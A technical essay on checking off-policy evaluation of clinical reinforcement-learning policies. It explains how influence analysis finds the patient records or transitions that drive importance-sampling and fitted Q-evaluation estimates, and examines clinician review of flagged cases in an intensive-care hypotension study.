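Dividing by the estimate makes relative influence depend on where the reward scale puts zero. Changing the units of the reward makes no difference, because the factor cancels. The AI Clinician study scored survival as +100 and death as −100, and the time-step study scored them as 100 and 0. A third option is to score them as 0 and −100. Without discounting, all three scales rank every policy in the same order, but they give different relative influences. In the example with eight equal survivors, each of the eight has a relative influence of 4.8% on the first scale. On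 the second, the estimate becomes 85 and their relative influence drops to 2.0%. On the third, the estimate becomes −15 and their relative influence rises to 11%. A 5% threshold flags two of the eleven patients on the first two scales and all eleven on the third, although the patients, weights and outcomes are the same.

An estimate close to zero makes every patient look important. This could happen in practice. Gottesman and colleagues' intensive-care study used rewards between −1 and 0 based on blood pressure, so in a healthier group of patients the estimate would be nearer zero, and each patient's relative influence would rise for that reason alone.

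Dividing a patient's influence by the claimed improvement (the estimate minus the doctors' average) avoids the problem, because moving the zero shifts the estimate and the average equally, so their difference stays the same. In the original five-patient example, patient 1's influence is then 133% of the improvement on all three scales. If a patient's influence is negative and larger than 100% of the improvement, removing that patient takes the estimate below the doctors' original average. The ratio becomes unstable when the improvement is close to zero, but then there is little claimed improvement to check.

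### The same data under different estimators

Gottesman and colleagues also tested whether the most influential patients depend on the choice of estimator. They used a simulator of tumour growth with a monthly decision on whether to give chemotherapy. They computed every trajectory's influence under ordinary, weighted and per-decision importance sampling from the same simulated dataset. The spread of influences differed between the three estimators, and so did the five most influential trajectories.

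In ordinary importance sampling, a patient strongly affects the estimate when the product of their weight and return is far from the average product. In WIS, the return has to be far from the estimate. In per-decision importance sampling, a patient whose doctors departed from the policy late in the stay can still affect the estimate through earlier rewards. This difference from ordinary importance sampling disappears when the only reward comes at the end of the stay, as in the AI Clinician study.

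The experiment used one simulated dataset and no clinician reviewed the trajectories, so it can't show which estimator leads to the most useful charts. It does show that if a paper's main estimate comes from a doubly robust estimator, but clinicians checked the patients who were influential under WIS, their approval is only weak evidence for that estimate. Researchers need to compute influence with the same estimator, weight caps and softening that produced the main estimate.

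## Which transitions drive a fitted Q-evaluation estimate

Removing a patient from an importance-sampling estimate takes one term out of a sum, but removing a single transition from fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) is harder to trace because it also changes the predictions for other patients, whose own records are unchanged. If the step in which the invented patient with pneumonia started norepinephrine is deleted, the predicted return of that treatment changes for everyone in a similar state. Predictions also change one step earlier for every patient the evaluation policy would bring into such a state, and so on back to admission.

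One way to measure a transition's influence on the estimate is to delete it and refit the model. The evaluation data in Gottesman and colleagues' intensive-care experiment had 6,863 transitions from 346 stays, so doing this for every transition would take 6,863 refits. They derived formulas for nearest-neighbour and linear regression that give every transition's influence from a single fit.

### The value as a matrix times the rewards

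Nearest-neighbour FQE predicts the return of a treatment by averaging over similar transitions. Two transitions are neighbours if doctors gave the same treatment in both and the starting states lie within a set distance, the radius. Gottesman and colleagues chose the distance measure with an intensivist. It compares 29 variables and weights some more heavily than others, for example 15 for mean arterial blood pressure and 3 for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function.

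Write transition $k$ as $(s_k, a_k, r_k, s'_k)$ and let the policy recommend one treatment, $\pi_e(s)$, in each state. Let $q_k$ be the predicted return of the treatment the patient received, and $q'_k$ the predicted return of the treatment the policy would give next, in state $s'_k$. The regression target is then $y_k = r_k + \gamma q'_k$. Two matrices record who counts as similar to whom:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1/N_i & \text{if } j \text{ is a neighbour of } (s_i, a_i)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad M'_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1/N'_i & \text{if } j \text{ is a neighbour of } (s'_i, \pi_e(s'_i))\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

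$N_i$ and $N'_i$ are the numbers of neighbours in each case. Every transition is its own neighbour in $M$. In $M'$, the neighbours are patients who resembled patient $i$ one step later and received what the policy would have given then. Averaging over neighbours is the same as multiplying by these matrices, so $q = My$ and $q' = M'y$. Putting the second equation into the definition of the target gives

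$$y = r + \gamma M' y = \left(I + \gamma M' + \gamma^2 M'^2 + \cdots\right) r, \qquad q = My = \Phi r, \qquad \Phi = M\left(I + \gamma M' + \gamma^2 M'^2 + \cdots\right)$$

The sum ends if every chain of neighbours eventually reaches the end of a stay, where there is no next treatment and the row of $M'$ is all zeros.

$\Phi_{ik}$ is the average number of times a simulated course of treatment starting from transition $i$ passes through transition $k$, with later visits discounted. The course is stitched together from patient records. It first moves from $i$ to one of its neighbours, chosen at random. It then takes the treatment the policy recommends for the state that patient reached, and moves to a random patient who received that treatment in a similar state. This step repeats until a stay ends.

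Gottesman and colleagues estimate the policy's value by averaging $q_i$ over the first transition of each stay, using only transitions in which doctors gave the recommended treatment. The estimate is therefore a weighted sum of all the observed rewards, $\hat V = \sum_k \varphi_k r_k$, where $\varphi_k$ is the average of $\Phi_{ik}$ over those first transitions. These weights resemble importance weights, but each applies to a single step. If a patient's doctors departed from the policy on day two, that step may get no weight while the rest of the stay still contributes to the estimate.

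### What changes when one transition leaves

Gottesman and colleagues define the individual influence $I_{i,j}$ as the change in the prediction $q_i$ when transition $j$ is removed from the data. They average $I_{i,j}$ over the starting transitions to get the total influence of transition $j$, which is the change in the policy's estimated value.

Removing $j$ changes $q_i$ directly if $j$ is one of the $N_i$ transitions that $q_i$ averages over. The average over the other $N_i - 1$ is $(N_i q_i - y_j)/(N_i - 1)$, which differs from $q_i$ by $(q_i - y_j)/(N_i - 1)$.

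The removal also changes $q_i$ through other patients. Take any transition $k$ that leads to a state where $j$ was one of the neighbours behind the prediction. By the same arithmetic $q'_k$ changes, and the target $y_k$ changes by $\gamma$ times as much. For $q_i$, this is the same as changing the reward $r_k$, and $\Phi_{ik}$ gives the effect of that. Adding both effects:

$$I_{i,j} = \mathbb{1}[j \text{ is a neighbour of } i]\,\frac{q_i - y_j}{N_i - 1} + \gamma\sum_{k} \Phi_{ik}\, c_{kj}, \qquad c_{kj} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q'_k - y_j}{N'_k - 1} & N'_k > 1 \\[2mm] -\,y_j & N'_k = 1 \end{cases}$$

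where $k$ runs over the transitions that lead to $j$. When $N'_k = 1$, the prediction $q'_k$ rested on $j$ alone. Its value was $y_j$, and without $j$ it falls to zero, so the term has a minus sign. The published equation has a plus sign there, which contradicts the sentence in the paper that describes the drop to zero. It also uses $\hat q_j$, the average over $j$'s own neighbours, where $y_j$ belongs. A program that copied the equation would get the direction wrong for the transitions with the least support, and could report that a patient who was holding the estimate up was dragging it down.

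In the simplest case, 20 similar transitions at the last step of a stay have an average reward of 0.5, and one of them has a reward of 1. Removing that transition changes the prediction by $(0.5 - 1)/19 = -0.026$, or 5.3% of the estimate, just over the 5% threshold. With 40 similar transitions, the change is 2.6%, so the transition is not flagged. If there are no other similar transitions, removing it leaves no data to support the prediction.

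We can add an earlier step with no reward and no discounting. Ten patients start in a similar state. Five move to the state whose predicted return of 0.5 comes from the 20 transitions above, and five move to a state with a predicted return of 0.3, so the policy's value is 0.4. Removing the transition with reward 1 lowers the prediction for the first five patients by 0.026. They are half of the starting group, so the value falls by 0.013, or 3.3%, even though none of the ten starting records has changed. Removing one of the five starting transitions that lead to the better state lowers the value directly, by $(0.5 - 0.4)/9 = 0.011$, or 2.8%.

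### When the formula is only approximate

Removing $j$ also changes $\Phi$, because the remaining neighbours then share the courses that used to pass through $j$. Gottesman and colleagues leave out this change and use the $\Phi$ from the full data. This is exact if no course could have had $j$ as a neighbour twice. In intensive care, though, a stable patient's next state often looks much like the current one, so a course can return to the same group of neighbours and have $j$ among them again.

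Suppose five transitions are all neighbours. Four end the stay, one with a reward of 1 and three with a reward of 0. The fifth has a reward of 0 and leaves the patient in the same condition, so all five are neighbours again at the next step. Without discounting, the predicted return is 0.25. Removing the transition with reward 1 leaves only rewards of 0, so the predicted return falls to 0 and the true change is −0.25. The formula with the full-data $\Phi$ gives −0.234. The error is small here and shrinks as the number of neighbours grows. An exact calculation would require solving a small set of equations, one for each transition that leads to $j$.

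### Computing cost

The influence calculation takes much less computation than the FQE it checks. According to Gottesman and colleagues, FQE takes on the order of $N^2T$ operations for $N$ transitions and $T$ rounds, while computing all the influences takes on the order of $N$ times the number of starting transitions. With 6,863 transitions, up to 49 rounds and at most 346 starting transitions, that is about 2.3 billion operations for FQE and 2.4 million for the influences, ignoring constant factors.

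This assumes that only a few transitions lead to each $j$, so the sum over $k$ is short. The paper's appendix suggests skipping any $j$ with too many of them, on the grounds that its influence can't reach the threshold. With a maximum return of 1, an estimate of 0.5 and a threshold of 5%, the cutoff would be 40 transitions. But suppose 100 patients reach a state in which the policy recommends a treatment that only one similar patient received. The shortcut would skip that patient's record because 100 transitions lead to it, even though every prediction for those 100 patients depends on it. It is safer to screen on $N'_k$, the number of similar transitions that share each prediction, because a record can have a large influence when that number is small.

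### The linear version

Linear FQE describes each state and treatment by a list of $D$ numbers, $\psi(s,a)$, and predicts the return as a weighted sum of them, $\psi(s,a)^\top w$. Write $\psi_k$ for the features of transition $k$ and $\psi'_k$ for the features of its next state with the recommended treatment. Fitting the targets $r_k + \gamma \psi_k'^\top w$ by least squares, and requiring that another round leave $w$ unchanged, gives

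$$w = C^{-1}\sum_k r_k\psi_k, \qquad C = \sum_k \psi_k\left(\psi_k - \gamma\psi'_k\right)^\top$$

Gottesman and colleagues include $\gamma$ in their definition of the next-step features and then multiply by $\gamma$ again, so their formula, taken literally, discounts twice. The slip has no effect when $\gamma = 1$, the value they used for the intensive-care data.

Removing transition $j$ subtracts $\psi_j\psi_j^\top$ from $C$ and adds $\gamma\psi_j\psi_j'^\top$. Each of these is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates an inverse after such a change without computing it again. Applying it twice gives

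$$B_j = C^{-1} + \frac{C^{-1}\psi_j\psi_j^\top C^{-1}}{1 - \psi_j^\top C^{-1}\psi_j}, \qquad C_{-j}^{-1} = B_j - \frac{\gamma B_j\psi_j\psi_j'^\top B_j}{1 + \gamma\psi_j'^\top B_j\psi_j}$$

and the new coefficients are $w_{-j} = C_{-j}^{-1}\left(\sum_k r_k\psi_k - r_j\psi_j\right)$. Because both changes share the column $\psi_j$, a single update also works, and the total influence reduces to one line:

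$$I_j = -\,\frac{\bar\psi^\top C^{-1}\psi_j\; e_j}{1 - h_j}, \qquad e_j = r_j + \gamma\psi_j'^\top w - \psi_j^\top w, \qquad h_j = \left(\psi_j - \gamma\psi'_j\right)^\top C^{-1}\psi_j$$

Here $\bar\psi$ is the average feature list of the starting transitions, $e_j$ is the gap between transition $j$'s target and its prediction, and $h_j$ measures how far the fit depends on $j$ itself. With 20 similar transitions, the only feature is a constant 1, so $C^{-1} = h_j = 1/20$ and $e_j = 0.5$. The influence is $-0.025/0.95 = -0.026$, as before. With a single transition, $h_j = 1$ and the linear formula divides by zero because no other transition supports the estimate.

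The linear formula also gives the correct value, −0.25, for the five transitions that loop back on themselves. It therefore suits a setting like the AI Clinician's, where each state-treatment pair can have its own feature and linear FQE is a set of averages.

Gottesman and colleagues report that computing all the linear influences takes on the order of $ND^3$ operations, against $ND^2$ for the original fit. The single update needs only matrix-vector products, so it computes the influences in order $ND^2$ operations too. With 29 variables and separate coefficients for 16 treatments, $D$ would be 464, and the update would reduce the computation by a factor of several hundred.

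This assumes that FQE's repeated regressions converge to the solution $w$, and sometimes they don't. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that fitted Q-methods can diverge even with infinite data, exact optimisation and a simple model that can represent the right answer. For example, if every observed step has the feature 1, a reward of 1 and a next-step feature of 2, with $\gamma = 0.99$, successive rounds give $w = 1$, 2.98, 6.90 and keep growing without limit, while the formula for $w$ gives −1.02. Influences computed from that formula would describe an estimate FQE never reaches, so researchers should check that the rounds converge before they trust a list of flagged cases.

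### What makes a transition influential

The nearest-neighbour formula multiplies three things: how often courses under the policy reach the states where $j$ supports the prediction, one over the number of other transitions that share the prediction, and the distance between $j$'s target and the average of its group. If any of these is close to zero, so is $j$'s influence. A transition in which doctors gave a treatment that the policy never recommends in similar states has no influence, whatever happened to the patient.

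Gottesman and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that moves across a plane. It starts at the origin and takes noisy steps of length 1 along a diagonal, and the reward is highest in an area on its usual path. They left one region full of data and deleted most of the transitions in two others, then repeated the experiment 200 times with new data. Transitions in one thinned region had much more influence than those in the full region, because fewer neighbours shared each prediction. Transitions in the other thinned region had just as few neighbours but almost no influence, because they didn't lead to any reward. Every step used the same action, so the experiment doesn't test how agreement with the policy affects influence.

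A transition that leads to a very high reward can also have little influence if its neighbours do equally well. When 20 similar patients all recover, removing one of them does not change the estimate.

The number of neighbours depends on the radius, which the researcher chooses. In the case with 20 similar transitions, widening the radius to bring in 20 more with the same average would halve the influence and take the record off the list. The new neighbours resemble the patient less, so the estimate may be no more trustworthy than before. A paper that reports no influential transitions should also report the radius, and preferably how the list changes with a smaller radius.

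### Influential sequences

Influential transitions are often consecutive. Gottesman and colleagues commonly found sequences in which removing one transition had the same effect as removing all of them. This happens when a patient takes an unusual path and each step is the only data supporting the value estimate for the step before.

Suppose ten patients start in a similar state and nine go on to states with a predicted return of 0.4. The tenth goes through a run of five further steps that no other patient shares, ending with a reward of 1. The policy's estimated value is 0.46. Removing any one of the five steps breaks the run and lowers the estimate to 0.36, a relative influence of 22%, and removing all five has the same effect. A clinician who saw five flags of 22% might conclude that the estimate had five weak points, when it has only one. This problem is the reverse of the masking that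 affects weighted importance sampling.

Gottesman and colleagues suggest showing the clinician one transition to represent the whole sequence, which keeps the list short. A program could do this by flagging the most influential transition, removing it, recomputing the influences, and flagging another only if its influence is still above the threshold. In the run of five steps, the influences of the other four would drop to zero after the first removal. In Gottesman and colleagues' intensive-care data, two of the six flagged transitions came from the same patient's stay.

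The drawback is that an error may be in a step the clinician doesn't see. If the first step of the run looks ordinary but a wrong blood pressure at the last step produced the reward, a clinician who sees only the first step can approve it without catching the mistake. The clinician should at least see the whole run around the flagged step.

### Dead ends

Sometimes an influential transition leads to a state where no similar patient received the treatment the policy recommends next. Gottesman and colleagues call this a dead end. They conclude that the policy can't be evaluated on the data, and that no clinician needs to review the case to establish this. Researchers can still use the dead end to identify which kind of patient and treatment they would need to add to the data.

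One test used a cancer simulator and a policy of giving chemotherapy for 15 months, then none until month 30. The simulated doctors mostly followed the policy but sometimes chose at random. With plenty of data, the method flagged nothing, and the value estimate was within 1% of the truth. With less data but otherwise the same conditions, the estimate was off by 38%, and the method flagged an influential sequence that ended in a dead end. The warning was clearly right here because the simulator's true value is known, but two examples can't show how often the method misses problems or gives false warnings.

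A dead end has an empty row in $M'$, like the last step of a stay, so its future return counts as zero. In the intensive-care study, 0 was the highest reward and meant that blood pressure was acceptable. Unless the program handles dead ends separately, a policy that takes patients where no data exist gets the best possible score from that point on. If survival were scored as +100 and death as −100, a dead end would count as an even chance of survival. The program therefore needs a marker to distinguish the real end of a stay from missing data.

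The 5% threshold can also miss dead ends that are individually small. Without discounting, $\varphi_k$ is the average number of times a course passes through transition $k$, so the sum of $\varphi_k$ over all dead ends is the share of courses that run out of data. If 2% of courses ended at each of thirty dead ends, the rule would probably flag none of them, yet 60% of courses would have no data to support their final part. This total would be useful to report next to the influences.

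On the intensive-care data, Gottesman and colleagues tested a policy that recommended the most common treatment among a state's 50 nearest neighbours, so it was unlikely to produce many dead ends. A policy meant to improve on common practice recommends rarer treatments and will produce dead ends more often.

### Neural networks

Many FQE models today are neural networks, and the exact formulas don't apply to them. Removing a transition from a nearest-neighbour model first changes the predictions for similar patients, whereas removing one from a network's training data changes the learned parameters and therefore the predictions for all patients at once. Gottesman and colleagues note that sequences of neighbours and dead ends only make sense for nearest-neighbour models. A researcher using a neural FQE model can still count how many similar patients received a recommended treatment, but the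 network returns a confident-looking estimate even if that count is zero.

The usual substitute is a first-order approximation, which estimates the effect of giving a record slightly less weight and extends it to removing the record entirely. Statistical work on FQE already supplies the pieces. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) derives an influence function for whole trajectories in the course of proving how precise an estimate can be. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators*, extend the theory of FQE's errors to smooth models, including networks. Their variance formula implies that, for $N$ transitions and a stay of $H$ steps,

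$$I_j \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nu_h^\top\, \Sigma_h^{-1}\, \nabla f_h(s_j, a_j)\; e_{h,j}$$

Here $f_h$ is the model for step $h$, $\nabla f_h(s_j,a_j)$ is the gradient of its prediction with respect to its parameters, and $e_{h,j}$ is the target minus the prediction. $\Sigma_h$ is the average product of each gradient with itself over the data, and $\nu_h$ is the average gradient over the states and treatments patients would meet at step $h$ under the evaluation policy. The formula has the same structure as the linear one, except that it doesn't divide by $1 - h_j$.

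Zhang and colleagues use these quantities for error bounds and confidence intervals, not to flag cases. Their theory also assumes a single best set of parameters, which an ordinary network doesn't have, because swapping two of its hidden units leaves its predictions unchanged. For a network with 100,000 parameters, $\Sigma_h$ has ten billion entries, so any practical version would have to approximate it too.

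The missing division causes a more basic problem, as the example of similar transitions shows. The record to remove has a reward of 1, and the average is 0.5 in the first three rows.

| Similar transitions | True change | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.0128 | −0.0125 |
| 20 | −0.0263 | −0.0250 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | no data left | 0 |

The approximation is good when many patients support the prediction. With two patients it is half the true size, and with one it is zero, because the model fits a lone record perfectly and so the error the formula relies on is zero. A flexible network can fit an unusual patient almost exactly, so the approximation may give its lowest scores to the records a clinician should see.

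Recent research on data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training records, suggests that such approximations are hard to get right. Most of the reinforcement-learning work concerns online training, in which a program collects new data as it learns. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe *A Snapshot of Influence* as the first study of data attribution in this setting. Within one round of training, they scored each record by how closely its training gradient matched the gradient of a goal, and they tested the scores on small games, control tasks and language-model training. The most harmful records had inaccurate estimates of how good an action was, and removing the worst of them improved training.

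*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea across several rounds and compared its scores with actual retraining. On two simulated robots, the rank correlation between the predicted and observed effects of removing data was about 0.19 and 0.22, better than the simpler gradient method's 0.06 and 0.14. But with correlations this low, a clinician's reading list based on the scores would include many cases that hardly matter and leave out some that do.

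These results don't transfer directly to clinical evaluation, which is simpler in one respect. In online training, removing a record changes what the program does next and so which data it collects. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, proves that replaying the recorded data can't in general recover this effect. Past intensive-care records don't change when the model does, so Rege classes the influence method of Gottesman and colleagues as addressing a separate problem, the sensitivity of an estimator on a fixed batch of data. But Rege also cites work showing that practical influence functions often approximate something other than leave-one-out retraining, and that warning applies to fixed datasets too.

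Other studies use fixed data to explain a policy's behaviour. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trace a policy's actions to segments of past behaviour. *TREX* (2026) describes a method that removes trajectories, trains smaller policies on the rest and attributes changes in behaviour to the removed trajectories. Both could help explain why a policy recommends a vasopressor, but neither measures how much the policy's estimated value depends on one patient.

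No published method seems to identify the individual records that drive a neural FQE estimate. The closest is probably the one in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which is for networks that learn $Q$ from stored experience. Each experience is assigned a random half of the network's parameters, and training on it uses only that half. The other half then provides an estimate of what the network would predict without that experience. For a simulated humanoid robot, this took about one day, compared with an estimated 462 days for retraining without each experience in turn.

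Because nobody could run the 462 days of computation, Hiraoka and colleagues used a weaker check of accuracy. Training on an experience should reduce the network's error on it, and the method got this direction right more than 90% of the time in all four simulated robots. This test doesn't show whether the method correctly ranks experiences by their effect on a policy's value. The method also requires training the network with its masks from the start, so its scores would describe the masked model and might not apply to an already published FQE model.

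Plain retraining is more feasible for clinical datasets than those 462 days suggest. If one neural FQE fit took ten minutes, leaving out each of 346 patients would take about 58 hours on one machine, and leaving out each of 6,863 transitions about 48 days. Removing whole patients also accounts for the dependence between steps within a stay, which is why Zhang and colleagues resample whole episodes when they compute intervals. However, two networks trained on identical data from different random starting points can give different values. A researcher would therefore have to repeat each fit several times and flag a patient only when the change is clearly larger than the differences between repeats.

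## What a clinician decides about a flagged transition

Influence calculations produce a short list of transitions, but they can't establish whether those records are sound. Gottesman and colleagues leave that to a clinician, who decides whether each flagged transition is representative, meaning that giving the recorded treatment to a patient in the recorded state is likely to lead to the state recorded next.

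### The question put to the reviewer

In her first four hours, the invented patient with pneumonia received 600 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. By the end, her blood pressure was still low and she was passing less urine. A reviewer has to decide whether this often happens to patients like her after that treatment. The reviewer may think the doctors should have started norepinephrine immediately, but that opinion shouldn't affect the decision.

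Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) needs records of bad outcomes as much as good ones. Suppose ten similar patients received the same treatment, and seven recovered (scored 1) while three got worse (scored 0). The predicted return is 0.7. If a reviewer rejects the three records with bad outcomes because the treatment was a mistake, the prediction rises to 1, and the estimated value will be too high for any policy that repeats the mistake.

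Accepting or rejecting records also doesn't commit a clinician to a view of the policy. A clinician can accept every flagged record and still think the policy is reckless.

A reviewer may call a transition unrepresentative because the record is wrong, for example because a sensor slipped, or because the record is accurate but the patient responded unusually. Gottesman and colleagues apply the same rules to both cases. The two cases need different remedies because a wrong record should be corrected or removed, while an accurate one is evidence about how patients respond.

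### The decision rules

If no transition changes the estimate by more than the threshold, Gottesman and colleagues treat the evaluation as apparently reliable but warn that it could still fail in other ways. They allow "some confidence" in the estimate if the clinician validates every flagged transition. If the clinician rejects any, the researcher can declare the estimate unreliable, remove the rejected transitions and recompute it, or limit the claim to patients whose predictions don't depend on them. Gottesman and colleagues don't say how to choose among these options.

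Deleting a transition that the clinician rejects could raise the estimated value for no medical reason. If that transition was the only support for some prediction, deleting it leaves a dead end, which FQE scores as zero, the best possible score in the intensive-care study. The researcher therefore needs to rerun the influence analysis after each deletion and check for new dead ends before using the new estimate.

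The researcher can use the individual influences to limit the claim to patients whose predictions don't depend on the rejected record. Suppose 100 patients have an average predicted return of 0.50, and the ten whose predictions depend on that record average 0.90. The other ninety average $(50 - 9)/90 \approx 0.46$, which the researcher has to compare with the doctors' average for the same ninety patients. A clinician would also need a description of those patients that she could use at the bedside, such as "normal lactate on arrival".

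A clinician doesn't need to review a dead end, because they can't supply the missing outcomes by looking at the chart. Pei and colleagues tried to avoid dead ends before evaluation by keeping each policy close to practice at the Beijing hospital. They used the same adjusted probabilities in the importance ratios and in FQE, so both parts of the estimate were for the same policy.

A clinician's approval covers only the estimator that produced the list of flagged transitions. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four estimates for each policy, from simulated patient courses, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimator. A clinician who approved the transitions flagged using FQE would have checked only one of these four estimates.

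### Four simulated cancer datasets

Gottesman and colleagues first tried the rules on the tumour simulator, with the same chemotherapy policy as in the dead-end test. The first two datasets in the table come from that test. In all four datasets, the simulated doctors chose at random 30% of the time.

| Dataset | Error of the estimate | What the method flagged | Decision under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
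| Plenty of data, predictable response to treatment | under 1% | nothing | accept |
| Less data, predictable response | 38% | a sequence ending in a dead end | reject without review |
| Somewhat random response | 8% | several transitions on the expected course | clinician should validate |
| More random response, some extreme outliers | 23% | transitions that begin near the expected course and then leave it | clinician should reject |

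The rules separate the two better estimates from the two worse ones, but no clinician reviewed these cases. Gottesman and colleagues based the verdicts in the last two rows on what they expected a clinician to decide, and they could compare each transition with the expected course calculated from the simulator. A clinician would have to rely on experience instead. An estimate can also be wrong by more than the 5% threshold even when every flagged case deserves approval, as the 8% error shows.

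The outliers in the last dataset seem to have come from the simulator's randomness, so they were genuine responses. The estimate was poor because a few unusual patients influenced it too much. A clinician would be right to distrust it, but deleting the outliers might not fix it, because the true value reflects such patients in proportion to how often they occur. Gottesman and colleagues don't report the error without the outliers, so removing them and recomputing the estimate remains untested even where the true value is known.

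### The hypotension study

The researchers then worked with an intensivist on records of acute hypotension, a sudden and dangerous drop in blood pressure. Trials provide little guidance on treating it in intensive care, and treatment varies. The records came from MIMIC-III, which covers about 60,000 intensive-care admissions. The researchers kept adults on their first stay in a medical unit who stayed at least 24 hours and had seven or more mean arterial pressure readings of 65 mmHg or lower. They used only the first 48 hours of each stay because the intensivist advised that later care is often very different.

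This left 1,733 admissions. To save computation, the researchers used 346 stays (6,777 transitions) to learn the policy and another 346 (6,863 transitions) to evaluate it. The stays had between 7 and 49 transitions, with a median of 18.

Steps varied in length. A decision point occurred whenever doctors started, stopped or changed a treatment, provided blood pressure had been measured since the previous decision point. Doctors' decisions not to treat rarely appear in the records, so the researchers also added a decision point wherever the pressure fell below 60 mmHg with no other decision within an hour. They then added points so that no gap between them exceeded four hours.

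Each of the 16 possible treatments combined one of four fluid levels with one of four vasopressor levels. The state had 29 variables: 11 clinical measurements, 8 indicators of whether staff had taken certain measurements, and 10 summaries of earlier treatment. It included the latest value for most measurements, but the lowest blood pressure since the last decision.

The reward depended on the mean arterial pressure in the next state. It was 0 at 65 mmHg or above, −0.05 at 60, −0.15 at 55 and −1 at 40, changing linearly between those points. If the patient was passing at least 30 mL of urine an hour, any pressure of 55 or above scored 0, because clinicians worry less about mildly low pressure in an otherwise stable patient.

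Gottesman and colleagues liken their policy, which copies the most common treatment among the 50 most similar states, to a decision aid that suggests common practice. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) similarly builds policies for rheumatoid arthritis from the treatments doctors most often choose. According to the paper, a policy may partly violate the overlap assumption if it switches patients' treatments more often than doctors do. A policy that follows common practice is therefore an easy test for the influence method.

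### What the intensivist saw and decided

The method flagged six transitions, fewer than one in a thousand. For each, the researchers drew a column of five charts. The top two showed the treatments given, first as actual doses and then as the levels used in the analysis. The other three showed mean arterial pressure, urine output and the Glasgow Coma Score, a measure of consciousness. Red shading marked abnormal values and grey shading marked the flagged transition. The charts also showed the intensivist what happened before and after the transition.

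At the start of one flagged transition, the patient's blood pressure dropped sharply, but the patient received no treatment. This transition had a 29% influence on the estimate. The intensivist saw that the low value was a single reading in a stable series, and that the patient was alert with normal urine output. The reading was therefore either a measurement error or a brief drop of no clinical importance. When the researchers replaced it with the most recent normal value, 80 mmHg, and reran FQE and the influence analysis, the method no longer flagged the transition.

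In another case, the patient's consciousness dropped suddenly and blood pressure worsened, but treatment began only at the next step. The intensivist attributed the delay to a timestamp error. The researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, after which the transition no longer had a high influence.

Correcting a record isn't one of the three options in the decision rules. Unlike deletion, correction keeps the rest of the patient's data in the estimate, but it replaces a recorded value with the reviewer's best guess.

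The paper's appendix shows the other four flagged transitions as charts, without the intensivist's verdict on any of them. Under the rules, the estimate deserves some confidence only after a clinician has validated every flagged transition, so the published review is not enough to judge the estimate.

Gottesman and colleagues also don't report the policy's estimated value before or after the corrections. An influence of 29% means that deleting the transition would change the estimate by 29%, but readers can't tell in which direction, or how much replacing the reading with 80 mmHg changed it. The study also doesn't compare the estimate with the doctors' average, so it can't show whether the review made a claimed improvement more or less credible. It does show that the method led an intensivist to two records with probable faults, which is useful for debugging.

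### How data preparation can create a flagged case

The data preparation rules probably made the low reading more influential. Because the state used the lowest pressure since the last decision, one false reading could replace several normal ones. A reading below 60 mmHg could also have created its own decision point, at which the program recorded that doctors gave no treatment. If the pressure was normal again at the next step, FQE would have learned that severe hypotension can resolve without treatment.

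The same reading also affects the transition before it, because the reward depends on the next pressure. A false reading of 45 mmHg would give that transition a reward of −0.72, while the true pressure of 80 would give 0. If the preparation rules caused the problem, other stays may have it too. Changing the rule, for example to require two low readings in a row, would help all the affected stays, not just the one with the flagged reading.

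Using only a fifth of the admissions for evaluation could also have increased the number of flags. If the researchers had used all 1,387 admissions not needed to learn the policy, each prediction would have used about four times as many similar transitions. An influence of 29% might then have fallen to around 7%, and transitions that had an influence below 20% would probably not have been flagged. The larger sample would also have contained more false readings, but each would have had less effect on the estimate.

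### Why a clean rerun doesn't confirm a correction

Both corrections removed the flag, but this is weak evidence that they were right. A transition is influential when few similar ones share its predictions. Replacing a very low blood pressure with 80 mmHg makes the transition resemble many others, so its influence would probably fall even if the original reading was correct. Changing the record to show fluids given earlier alters the recorded treatment, so FQE compares the transition with a different group of patients.

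In both cases, the intensivist assumed that the doctors at the bedside had acted sensibly. If they didn't treat a low pressure, the reading was probably false, and if they seemed to treat a deteriorating patient late, the recorded time was probably wrong. This is often a good inference, because the doctors could see things that aren't in the charts. But intensive-care staff do sometimes miss a falling pressure or treat it late. Correcting every such record removes the evidence that FQE needs about untreated hypotension to evaluate a policy that recommends waiting.

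The review also corrected only errors in records that individually had a large influence on the estimate. If a faulty sensor records 80 mmHg for a patient whose true blood pressure is 50, the record looks like hundreds of normal ones, so its influence is tiny and no clinician reviews it. A review of flagged cases will mostly find errors that make a patient look unusual.

### How far to trust one reviewer

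The hypotension study relied on one intensivist, who had also helped to prepare the data and choose the distance measure. Other studies suggest that a second reviewer might have disagreed on some cases. In *Semi automated adjudication of vital sign alerts in step-down units*, two experts independently judged 40 alerts from wards with less intensive monitoring than an intensive-care unit, and disagreed on 10. But they worked first from simplified plots chosen by a program, so the rate of disagreement may differ for full charts.

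*Artifacts annotations in anesthesia blood pressure data by man and machine* (Pasma, Wesselink and colleagues, 2020) tested how well a later review finds false readings. Two trained observers watched 88 operations and noted every disturbance in the blood-pressure signal. Another researcher, with access to the complete health record, then looked for false readings in the stored data. Of 5,711 one-minute readings, the observers found 118 with more than 30 seconds of disturbed signal, and the later reviewer rejected 124. Only 38 readings were on both lists. For 75 of the rejected readings, the observers had recorded no disturbance.

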